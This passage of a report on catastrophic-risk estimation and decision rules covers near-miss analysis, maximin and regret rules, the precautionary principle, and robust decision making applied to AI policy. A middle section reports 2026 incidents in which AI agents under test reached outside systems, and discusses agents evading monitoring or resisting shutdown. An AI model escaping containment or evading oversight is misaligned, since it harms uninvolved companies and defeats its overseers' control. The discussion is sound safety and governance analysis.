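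A more serious difficulty is that someone has to estimate what the risk would be if the analysis were wrong. In the table, the reported estimate stays at one in a million while the other two figures vary.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
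| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 101 in a million |

The answers differ almost a hundredfold, and the formula does not show which is right. The formula is more useful for limiting how much reassurance we take from a very small number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses how courts should handle such numbers, cites a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning is far greater than that, so the number's extreme smallness adds nothing to the case for safety.

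Any argument might be flawed, but Ord and colleagues argue that adding a second, independent one can greatly reduce this problem. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the overall risk in the developer's example falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. If a tenth of the flaws are shared, because both teams used the same data or the same mistaken assumption, the risk falls only to about 2.1 in a million.

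### Requirements that do not depend on the estimate

Regulators can also protect people against a bad estimate by imposing requirements that apply whatever the estimate is. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic assessment with fixed, or deterministic, requirements for events that society considers unacceptable. For example, aircraft designers must show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely they think that failure is. After 2008, bank regulators added a minimum ratio of capital to total lending and other assets, which a bank must meet even if it calculates from its own models that its assets are nearly riskless.

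Fixed requirements can still fail if the people who set them choose badly. Fukushima's designers planned for a lower tsunami than the one that hit in 2011. But fixed requirements do not depend on multiplying many estimates together, a method that produced some of the least credible numbers in nuclear safety.

Engineers can offer such guarantees because they designed the machine part by part, but AI developers did not design their models this way. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test of a million requests could still comply with a new one that differs from those tested. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, has so far had limited success in removing this uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend investing in AI systems that developers could prove safe, at least against the most severe risks, although nobody has yet built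 a frontier model of that kind.

Developers can place fixed limits around a model. For example, a bank could use software to block any AI payment above $10,000 unless an employee approves it. If the software works and the model cannot change or bypass it, the bank can know that the model cannot exceed the limit without approval, without having to understand the model. Developers rely on the same idea when they test AI agents in isolated computer environments.

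### The 2026 incidents as a test

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached computer systems outside the tests. In OpenAI's case, these included systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incidents offer a rare chance to compare developers' published safety policies with what happened.

Neither company's policy required a forecast, so there was none to score. The policies did show where the companies expected to need protection. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical when its agents reached Hugging Face, so its framework did not yet require safeguards during development. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. Both companies may have had other internal controls, but their published thresholds mainly guided decisions about which models they could safely release or develop further, and here the harm came from the testing.

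Bengio and colleagues warned in February 2026 that tests were becoming less reliable at detecting dangers. The incidents showed that tests can also create dangers.

A developer could argue that tests are meant to reveal dangerous behaviour, and that it is better to find it before release than afterwards. That is a reasonable defence of testing in general, but it is weaker for these tests because the agents reached the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part.

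The incidents show that an analyst should not assume that a test environment will contain an agent. They do not show that published estimates of an AI catastrophe are too low, because reaching an outside system is at most an early step on one path to a catastrophe, with many more to follow. Estimating how often containment fails would require the number of tests as well as the number of escapes. One escape in 10,000 comparable tests would give a 95 per cent range for the escape rate of about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, while one escape in 100 tests would give a range of about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. Developers could make this calculation possible by publishing how many tests they run and how they isolate the agents.

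### Learning from near misses

The nuclear industry has used near misses in this way for decades. Lewis and colleagues urged regulators to analyse events that might have led to an accident. According to the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the regulator set up a programme to do so in summer 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island.

Analysts can estimate how often core damage will occur even if no reactor core has ever melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains that staff take an event that happened and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. For example, if a plant loses its main cooling pumps and the remaining backup system fails one time in 1,000, the event scores 0.001. If 400 reactor-years produce 20 such events and one that scores 0.1, the scores add up to 0.12, which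 implies about 3 cases of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years.

The programme's first report estimated the rate of severe core damage for 1969 to 1979 at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the 1975 estimate. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the largest contributors were the Three Mile Island accident, a loss of instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California, and a cable fire. The fire's contribution supported Lewis and colleagues' doubts that fires were negligible.

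The new estimate may itself have been too high. American power reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, when even the lower figure implies about seven in that time. Plants improved after Three Mile Island, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the difference comes from those improvements and how much from an error in the estimate.

AI developers would face two obstacles in copying the programme. The first is that nuclear operators must report certain events, while AI incident records depend largely on voluntary reports. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records that American plants filed 165 reports in 2024, of which the regulator's staff set aside 141 and analysed 24. A law could remove this obstacle by requiring AI developers to report incidents. The second obstacle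 is harder to remove, because scoring a near miss requires knowing how likely the remaining safeguards are to fail. Engineers have data on backup pumps, but nobody has comparable data on whether staff would notice an escaped AI agent in time or whether it would resist being shut down. Regulators can start counting AI near misses now, but they cannot yet estimate how close most of them came to catastrophe.

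### Repeating the analysis and scoring its parts

Another check is to have a separate team repeat the analysis. If the teams disagree, at least one is wrong, and no accident is needed to find this out. For instance, analyses of Japanese reactors that restarted after Fukushima have produced core-damage rates well below those reported for comparable plants in other countries, which is a reason to examine the assumptions on both sides. Agreement is weaker evidence because the teams may have made the same mistake.

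A second team must also be able to follow the first team's work. Lewis and colleagues thought peer review was the best way to make such a complex study credible, but they found the 1975 report so obscure that outsiders had great difficulty tracing any calculation through it. AI developers create a similar obstacle when they remove important evidence from the public version of a risk report. Developers could give independent analysts confidential access to the full version and ask them to make their own estimate before seeing the developer's.

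Analysts can also score predictions about the steps that come before a catastrophe. Suppose a developer predicts each month that there is a 5 per cent chance of an agent evading its monitoring. Over 40 months, the developer should expect this to happen in about two of them. If the forecast were correct and the months were independent, the chance of it happening in six or more would be only about 1 in 70, so a developer that saw six should raise its estimate. Predictions about how soon attackers will defeat a new safeguard, or how a model will score on a dangerous-capability test, could be checked even sooner. Developers would need to publish their predictions beforehand, because people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it.

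A good score on the steps would make a risk model more credible, but it would not reveal a path the model leaves out. The analysts in 1975 gave too little weight to fires, and perfect failure rates for every pump and valve would not have exposed that mistake.

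## Which decision rules work when probabilities are missing or disputed?

Developers and regulators often have to decide before anyone can check the probability estimates. A decision rule is a procedure for choosing between options based on the payoff of each option in each possible future. The most familiar rule also requires a probability for every future, but others require only a range of probabilities, or none.

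Suppose the developer of a new frontier model can release it to everyone now, release it in stages to a growing group of vetted users, or delay it for a year. The payoffs in the table are invented and represent net benefit to society. Delay still brings a loss in the catastrophic future because another developer may release a similar model.

| Option | Benign future | Moderate harm | Catastrophe |
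|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | 20 | −400 |
| Staged release | 80 | 50 | −150 |
| Delay | 40 | 40 | −100 |

### Expected value

Christiaan Huygens used expected value in 1657 to work out what a game of chance is worth. The expected value of option a is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of the future in which it occurs:

EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

Here p(s) is the probability of future s, and u(a, s) is the payoff of option a in that future. If the three futures have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 per cent, immediate release scores 90 + 1.8 − 4 = 87.8, staged release 75 and delay 38.6, so the developer should release the model now.

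This answer depends heavily on the 1 per cent probability of catastrophe. If moderate harm stays at 9 per cent and catastrophe becomes more likely while the benign future becomes less likely, staging becomes the better choice when the probability of catastrophe reaches about 5.7 per cent. If people disagreed about this model as widely as the worried and sceptical forecasters of 2023, whose medians were 20 and 0.12 per cent, the worried group would stage the release and the sceptics would release it at once. Staging would also be better, even at 1 per cent, if immediate release lost 1,700 in a catastrophe instead of 400.

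An analyst with no probabilities could treat every future as equally likely, a rule often credited to Laplace. Staging and delay then tie at about −6.7, far ahead of immediate release at −93. But if the analyst splits the benign future into one with fast economic growth and one with slow growth, each with the original payoffs, staging scores 15 and delay 5, even though nobody has learned anything new.

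### Rules that use no probabilities

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule in the 1940s. The decision-maker finds the worst payoff of each option and chooses the option for which it is least bad:

maximise over a: min over s of u(a, s)

The maximin rule favours delaying, because the developer's worst payoff would be −100, compared with −400 and −150 for the other options. Wald compared a statistician's problem to a game against nature. That comparison fits a hacker better than an accident, because an accident has no aim.

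In 1951 L. J. Savage suggested looking at regret instead, which is the difference between what an option yields in a given future and what the best option would have yielded there:

r(a, s) = max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)

Under minimax regret, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if moderate harm | Regret if catastrophe | Largest regret |
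|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| Staged release | 20 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Delay | 60 | 10 | 0 | 60 |

Staging is best, by a small margin. With a computer, analysts can make the same calculation over thousands of simulated futures.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz, also in 1951, proposed a compromise between pessimism and optimism. The decision-maker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

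α × (worst payoff) + (1 − α) × (best payoff)

With α at 0.3, staging scores 11, delay −2 and immediate release −50. The rule uses only each option's best and worst outcomes, so staging would still score 11 if it lost 140 in the moderate future instead of gaining 50.

### Rules that use a range of probabilities

People often know more than these rules assume. A panel may be unable to agree on one probability of catastrophe but agree that it lies between 1 and 10 per cent. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule for such cases in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker works out the expected value of each option under every probability distribution in a set P, and judges the option by the lowest result:

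V(a) = min over p in P of Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

For the range from 1 to 10 per cent, with moderate harm still at 9 per cent, the lowest expected values are 42.8 for immediate release, 54.3 for staging and 26 for delay, so staging is best. The rule also accounts for the common choices in Ellsberg's experiment, since bets I and IV have the higher guaranteed chance of winning. The rule is the same as expected value if the set contains a single distribution, and the same as maximin if it contains every possible distribution.

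α-maxmin is a less pessimistic version that uses a weighted average of each option's lowest and highest expected values. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, Farber (2022) recommends it to regulators because it is simple and transparent. In the release example, staging is best if the lowest value gets more than about 53 per cent of the weight.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji went further in 2005 and gave each distribution its own weight. Suppose the panel thinks 1 per cent and 10 per cent are equally likely to be the right figure. The plain average is 65.3 for immediate release and about 64.7 for staging. If the decision-maker dislikes not knowing which figure is right, the model counts low results more heavily. For example, averaging the square roots of the scores and then squaring that average puts staging ahead by 64.2 to 63.3. However, Farber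 notes that people who are truly uncertain may be unable to weight the distributions, or even to list them.

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory asks how wrong an estimate could be before an option might give an unacceptable result. The decision-maker supplies a best estimate p̃ and a minimum acceptable payoff r. The robustness of an option is

ĥ(a) = the largest h for which EV(a) ≥ r for every p within h of p̃

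Suppose the best estimate of the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent and the expected payoff must be at least 50. Immediate release meets the requirement even if the estimate is up to 7.6 percentage points too low, and staging does so up to 10.9 points. Delay never meets it. If the requirement rises to 70, immediate release can tolerate an error of 3.6 points and staging only 2.2, so the info-gap ranking reverses. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that info-gap is maximin in another form, and that it considers only values near an estimate that may be far from the truth.

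Most of these rules replace the missing probability with some other judgement, as the next table shows for the release example.

| Rule | What someone must judge | Release now if | Stage if | Delay if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Probability of catastrophe | below 5.7% | 5.7% to 41% | above 41% |
| Maxmin expected utility | Highest credible probability | below 5.7% | 5.7% to 41% | above 41% |
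| Hurwicz | Weight on the worst payoff | below 7% | 7% to 44% | above 44% |
| Info-gap, starting from 1% | Lowest acceptable expected payoff | 64 to 88 | −18 to 64 | below −18 |
| Minimax regret | Nothing further | never | always | never |
| Maximin | Nothing further | never | never | always |

Staging does well here partly because the invented payoffs assume that it works. If a vetted user leaked the model, the loss from a catastrophe might be 350 instead of 150. Minimax regret would then favour delay, while maxmin expected utility with the 1 to 10 per cent range would favour immediate release. The rules deal with uncertainty about probabilities but treat the payoffs as known, although people may be just as unsure whether a restricted release would limit access to the model.

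### Objections to maximin and minimax regret

Maximin ignores likelihood, so under this rule the developer should delay even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion and the benefits of release are a million times larger. The economist John Harsanyi gave the example of someone with a tedious job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago. Under maximin this person must refuse, because the plane to Chicago might crash. Limiting the rule to plausible outcomes would require a judgement about their probability.

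The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was reasonable only when the decision-maker has little basis for probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to decide when precaution is justified. They fit the release example poorly, since delay gives up 60 in the benign future and still risks a loss of 100. They would fit better if the new model offered only small conveniences and delaying it made everyone safe.

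The weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose the developer could also cancel the model for good, with payoffs of 0, 0 and −50. The best result in a catastrophe is now −50, so the largest regret for staging rises from 50 to 100. Cancelling also has a largest regret of 100, and delay stays at 60. Under the rule, the developer should now delay instead of staging, although the payoffs of those two options have not changed. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing extra options. Regulators can protect themselves by fixing the list of options before they see the payoffs, but someone still has to decide what belongs on it.

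In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor listed conditions that a rule for choosing without probabilities might reasonably meet, and showed that no rule can meet them all. Maximin, minimax regret, Hurwicz's rule and the equal-probability rule each break at least one.

### The Bayesian case

Bayesians conclude that people should return to a single set of probabilities, however rough. They can point to cases where using a range leads people to turn down a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Adam Elga published such an argument in 2010. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a serious accident next year is between 1 and 10 per cent, and receives two offers, one after the other.

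| Bet | If there is no accident | If there is an accident | Lowest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | gain $1 | lose $15 | −$0.60 |
| B | lose $0.50 | gain $17 | −$0.33 |

Under maxmin expected utility, this person refuses both bets. Anyone who accepted both would gain at least 50 cents whatever happened. A person using a single probability would never refuse both, because at every probability at least one bet has a positive expected value.

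A defender of ranges can reply that someone who knows both offers are coming should consider them together and accept. That is less useful to a regulator who makes hundreds of decisions without knowing what later ones will be.

Bayesians also think a cautious person needs no special rule. Someone who fears a catastrophe more than the table implies can enter a larger loss, and staging will then have the higher expected value. Farber defends the dislike of unknown odds differently, arguing that if two models of a situation have completely different implications, we probably do not understand it, and the truth may match neither. People in Ellsberg's experiment know which colours the urn can contain, but in real life there might be possibilities that nobody has listed.

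Farber's point is a good reason to distrust a precise 5.5 per cent, but the developer still has to choose, and the best choice depends on the probability of catastrophe. The developer could therefore ask the panel only whether that probability is above or below 5.7 per cent. People who would never agree on a number may agree on that. If they do not, the argument for using a single probability gives the developer no way to decide whose to use.

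### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a less formal decision rule that countries have written into treaties and laws. Its weak form, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This form does not specify how much a government should spend or which threats it should take seriously.

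A stronger form of the precautionary principle appears in the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. OpenAI's rule of adding safeguards when it cannot rule out danger is similar in spirit. Nobody can yet prove a frontier model safe, so a strict reading of the Wingspread Statement would forbid almost any release.

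The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strict reading of the precautionary principle would forbid the alternatives as well. Delay might deprive hospitals of a better way to find tumours, or leave the market to a less careful company. If the principle forbids every course that threatens serious harm, it forbids all three options in the release example. In practice, people avoid this result by noticing some dangers and overlooking others. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a principle should not recommend a precaution that it would itself forbid. That removes the contradiction, but the decision-maker must then compare the harms on both sides, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

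Sunstein has also proposed a principle that applies only to catastrophes, in versions that Farber lists from mildest to strictest. The mildest requires regulators to take even very unlikely catastrophes into account. Expected value already does this, and at a probability of 1 per cent it still favours immediate release. A stricter version adds a margin of safety that depends on its cost. Staging would provide a margin but lower expected value by 12.8. The strictest version requires regulators to identify the worst case and try to eliminate it. None of the developer's options would eliminate it, though delay comes closest.

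More recently, Sunstein has endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, within limits meant to keep its use sensible. Carpenter and colleagues cite his 2023 argument that regulators must allow for Knightian uncertainty because some of it will never go away. He now favours precaution more than he did, but he still considers its costs, which the strong precautionary principle leaves out.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

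The release example assumes a catastrophe of known size. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that when the size has no limit, expected value may give no usable answer. He was writing about climate change, where scientists cannot rule out warming far above their best estimates.

Weitzman made the usual assumption that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. In his model its worth is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η is a positive number, so it grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He then supposed that Y, the logarithm of future consumption, follows a bell curve whose width analysts must estimate from a limited number of observations. Once they allow for their uncertainty about the width, the distribution of Y becomes a Student's t-distribution, which has fat tails. Extreme outcomes are still rare, but their probability falls only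 as a power of their size.

The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is the average of e^(−ηY). As Y falls, e^(−ηY) grows exponentially, while the probability of such low values of Y shrinks much more slowly, so the average is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to make the future slightly safer.

A simpler example shows how expected loss can grow without limit. Let utility be −1/C, where C is consumption and its present level is 1. A fall in consumption to a tenth of that level takes utility from −1 to −10, and a fall to a hundredth takes it to −100. Suppose the first fall has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each further tenfold fall is a fifth as likely as the one before. The falls then add about 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and so on to the expected loss, so the total has no upper bound. If each further fall were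 only a twentieth as likely as the one before, the amounts added would roughly halve each time and the total would stay below about 0.02.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The infinite result requires both fat tails and a utility that falls without limit. He also pointed out that people do not behave as the theorem implies. Societies accept a small chance of a fatal asteroid strike rather than spend everything they have on preventing one. Governments can also learn as the climate changes, and cut emissions faster if the news is bad.

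Weitzman agreed that the loss must have some limit, but he was concerned that the answer then depends on where the analyst sets it. In the example with the fat tail, if consumption cannot fall below a thousandth of its present level, the expected loss is about 0.08. If it can fall to a millionth, the expected loss is about 0.71, nine times as large, and no observation can show which limit is right.

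Nordhaus therefore seems right that the theorem does not justify unlimited spending, and Weitzman seems right that a single estimate of expected loss can rest on an arbitrary assumption. They differ less on policy than the mathematics suggests. Farber quotes Nordhaus comparing emissions to "planetary roulette" and recommending that society pay a premium to avoid it, though he admits that its size is hard to work out. The theorem would also be a poor argument for delaying AI, because if every option leaves some fat-tailed chance of disaster, every expected loss is infinite and comparing them cannot rank the options.

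### Circular A-4 and catastrophic risk

American agencies weigh the costs and benefits of new regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version deals briefly with missing probabilities. If scientific uncertainty is too great, an agency may present several plausible scenarios without numerical likelihoods, add any information about which is most likely, and consider doing more research before making the rule. Farber complains that the text does not explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them, so agencies may give a possible catastrophe little attention in an analysis full of exact figures.

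Leaving out uncertain numbers can bias an analysis. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on some health benefits of cleaner air because it thought the figures conveyed too much certainty. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency would still estimate the reductions in emissions, and the Clean Air Act does not make its standards depend on comparing costs with benefits. When a decision does depend on that comparison, readers may treat a missing benefit as zero.

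OMB issued a longer version of the circular in November 2023. In comments on the draft, LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, had asked OMB to cover catastrophic and existential risks and to give more guidance on irreversible outcomes and on uncertainty about which model is right. The final version dropped the presumption that agencies should be risk-neutral. A risk-neutral agency treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $90,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $900. In its explanation of the changes, OMB recommended using certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people would value the same as a gamble. It also estimated how quickly the value of extra money falls as people become richer. On that estimate, a household with $100,000 should pay about $3,700 to avoid the 1 per cent risk, about four times the expected loss.

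Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, objected that regulations affect large populations, where the average over many cases is what matters. OMB agreed that agencies could ignore risk aversion when the effect on each person is modest, but not when a few people face very large losses. Dudley's argument is also weak for a catastrophe that hits everyone at once, because there are no other cases to average it with.

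OMB distinguished risk aversion from the precautionary principle, which it took to mean more caution than is best for people's welfare. It also warned against confusing risk aversion with the dislike of unknown odds that Ellsberg described. This distinction shows why certainty equivalents are of little help under deep uncertainty, since they can't be calculated without probabilities.

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 is in force. The 2023 version had applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, as GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023) explains. The White House (2025) then issued an executive order directing OMB to revoke it and reinstate the text of 17 September 2003. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, dates the change to January 2025,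 while *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) puts it in February. Farber's 2022 criticisms of the 2003 text therefore apply again. Cordes, who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, thinks the older text is still useful but could have been better.

Farber suggests that agencies that want to do more than describe scenarios ask three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how much weight should each have? Politicians and the public can understand these questions, and officials who answer them have to state their value judgements openly instead of leaving them implicit in a technical model.

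Calling an outcome "plausible" still involves an unstated judgement about probability. Suppose an agency applies these questions to the release example and gives the worst outcome a weight of 30 per cent. If it considers the catastrophe plausible, staging is best, with a score of 11. If it does not, the worst outcome is moderate harm, and immediate release is best, by 76 to 71. An agency using this method would need to publish its reasons for including or excluding the catastrophe, as well as its chosen weight, because including the catastrophe changes the answer in this example.

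## How does robust decision making test a policy against many futures?

Robust Decision Making (RDM) tests a proposed policy against hundreds or thousands of futures, whereas Farber's questions lead an agency to compare only two, the best and worst plausible outcomes. Analysts use a computer model to work out how the policy would perform in each future, then look for the conditions that make it fail. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 RAND report by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, set out the method. American water agencies have since used it in their planning, but for AI there are so far only proposals and partial attempts.

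### Predict-then-act and its reverse

Much policy analysis follows what Lempert and his colleagues call "predict-then-act". Experts first agree on how likely each future is, and analysts then use those likelihoods to rank policies. Governments do this when they rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top.

Preparing for a predicted future can leave people unready for a slightly different one. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020. Planners expected a pandemic, but they did not prepare for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19.

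People can also treat a range of futures as a single forecast. Inkstain's *Plan for a specific bad news future on the Colorado* (2014) describes a common misreading of a Colorado River study. In one set of climate projections, the median fall in the river's flow over 50 years was about 9 per cent. Some readers treated that median as the new reality and argued for measures to match it, although half the projections in the set showed a larger fall.

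In robust decision making (RDM), analysts start with a policy and ask what would have to be true for it to fail. They run a model hundreds or thousands of times to see how the policy performs across different futures, instead of using the model to describe one best-estimate future (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013, *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*). The parties to the decision discuss probabilities only at the end, when they know which uncertainties affect the choice.

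### The five steps on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states, as well as farms and cities in Mexico. In 2010 the states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river with them, began a study of the next 50 years and used RDM to find where their existing arrangements would fail. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) calls the uncertainty there deep because the current drought has been unexpectedly long and severe, projections of flow and demand vary widely, and the people involved have different priorities.

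The planners first frame the decision by agreeing on four things. The first is the set of uncertainties they cannot control, here the river's flow and the demand for water. The second is the set of options, such as conservation, reusing wastewater and removing salt from seawater. The third is a model that connects the two, and the Bureau already had one that simulated 12 reservoirs month by month until 2060. The fourth is the set of measures of success. One was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet. Another was to send a ten-year average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year (about 9 billion cubic metres) from the upper states to the lower ones.

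In the second step, the analysts ran the model on 23,508 futures, which combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules. Some of the flows came from historical records, some from evidence about ancient climates and some from climate models.

The third step is scenario discovery, in which a computer searches the results for a short description of the futures where the policy fails. The lower states were vulnerable if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. Such conditions had already occurred in the historical record. In the climate projections, which were all at least 2°F warmer, the states could be vulnerable even if slightly more rain and snow fell than in the past.

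Next, the parties compare the trade-offs between options. In this case, they assembled four packages of measures: one focused on a reliable water supply, one focused on the environment, one combining all the measures in those two, and one containing only the measures they shared. In futures where the river was declining, the reliability package and the combined one left Lake Mead critically low in the fewest years, but they cost roughly $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well and cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year.

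The last step is to revise the options and test them again. In a 2015 follow-up study, Evan Bloom varied how low the reservoirs or recent flows had to fall before the next measure began. Plans that started measures sooner failed in fewer futures but could cost more. Bloom also found many futures in which none of the measures was enough. If the chance of a severe decline was about 30 per cent or more, the states would probably need more drastic changes, such as new water markets.

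The states then developed the measures they were least likely to regret. They could agree on these first steps without agreeing on a forecast. This is good evidence that RDM can help opponents work together, but weaker evidence that it leads to better results, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the river under an ordinary plan.

### How scenario discovery works

Benjamin Bryant and Lempert developed scenario discovery into a practical method in 2010. They judged a description of the failures by two figures:

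coverage = failures inside the description ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the description ÷ all futures inside it

High coverage means the description misses few failures, and high density means it includes few successes. Analysts also want a description simple enough to understand and use.

The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with a "box" containing every future. At each step, it compares thin slices from the ends of each uncertainty's range, such as the wettest tenth of the futures, and removes the one that leaves the highest share of failures in the box. Each cut tends to raise density (that share) and lower coverage (the share of all failures that the box still contains), so the analyst must decide where to stop.

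The EMA Workbench tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* follows Bryant and Lempert's work with 882 futures, of which 89, or about 10 per cent, are the cases that analysts want to explain. The first box contains 45 futures, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100 per cent. Its coverage is 51 per cent because it contains 45 of the 89 cases. But the box restricts six uncertainties, and a policymaker might prefer a less exact description with two or three conditions.

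### Eight futures for an AI testing policy

Suppose a government tests frontier AI models before release and takes no other precautions. It does not know whether AI capabilities will grow fast or slowly, whether developers' safeguards will work or fail, or whether officials will respond quickly or slowly if something goes wrong. With two possibilities for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures.

In this invented model, testing costs $1 billion, and there is no other loss if the safeguards hold. If they break, the harm is $10 billion, and fast growth and a slow response each triple it. The government wants to keep the total loss to $20 billion or less. The table also shows two possible additions to testing. A standing response team costs another $2 billion and makes every response quick. Limits on who can use the most capable models cost another $7 billion in lost benefits and cut the harm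 to a tenth.

| Growth | Safeguards | Response | Testing only ($ billion) | With response team | With access limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Hold | Quick | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Slow | Hold | Slow | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Fast | Hold | Quick | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Fast | Hold | Slow | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Slow | Break | Quick | 11 | 13 | 9 |
| Slow | Break | Slow | 31 | 13 | 11 |
| Fast | Break | Quick | 31 | 33 | 11 |
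| Fast | Break | Slow | 91 | 33 | 17 |

Testing alone fails in three futures, all with broken safeguards. An analyst could describe them in several ways.

| Description | Futures included | Failures included | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards break | 4 | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| Safeguards break and response is slow | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| Safeguards break and growth is fast | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |

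The first description captures every failure but includes one future in which testing is good enough. The other two have equal scores, so the algorithm cannot rank one above the other. The government might find the one about slow responses more useful, because it can train its own officials more easily than it can slow AI progress.

If the government adds a response team, testing fails in two futures instead of three, and these are exactly the futures in which safeguards break and growth is fast. With access limits, the policy meets the target in all eight futures, but the limits cost $5 billion more than the team whenever the safeguards hold.

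The choice then depends partly on how likely the safeguards are to break. If the four futures with broken safeguards are equally likely, testing alone has the lowest average loss when the chance of a break is below 10 per cent. The response team is best from 10 to about 31 per cent, and access limits are best above that. Two officials who put the chance at 15 and 30 per cent would therefore both choose the response team. An official who insisted on meeting the $20 billion target in every future would choose access limits whatever the probability.

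The government could revise the policy again by setting up the team now and adding the limits only if growth proves fast. This would meet the target in all eight futures. If the safeguards hold, it would cost $3 billion when growth is slow and $10 billion when growth is fast. It would work only if officials noticed the fast growth in time to add the limits.

### What researchers have done for AI

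No published study appears to have used a computer model to take an AI policy through all five steps. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, a project proposal from June 2026, says its writer had not come across any computational modelling of this kind in the field. It proposes building a free model that could generate tens of thousands of futures and that policy institutes could adapt to test their own plans. The writer worries that many institutes would be too busy to use the model, but expects no major difficulty in applying a proven method to a new subject. That expectation seems optimistic, because the Colorado planners already had a detailed model of their river and nobody has a comparable model for AI.

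In 2023, Max Reddel proposed testing AI policies with an agent-based model, in which simulated governments, companies and members of the public each follow their own rules and react to one another. A computer would find the futures in which existing policies do worst, search for combinations of measures that do better there, and retest the most promising combinations in tens of thousands of other futures. Reddel sketched how this might work for unfair AI systems and for existential risk, but he described the sketches as very rough and did not run a model.

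Mengesha and colleagues come closer to a practical application, using the principles of RDM to examine what governments must be able to do in an AI crisis, such as cutting off a model's computing power. They cover loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. For each danger, they choose three two-way distinctions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. Raters then judge whether each government capability would help in each scenario, whether anything could replace it and what side effects it would have.

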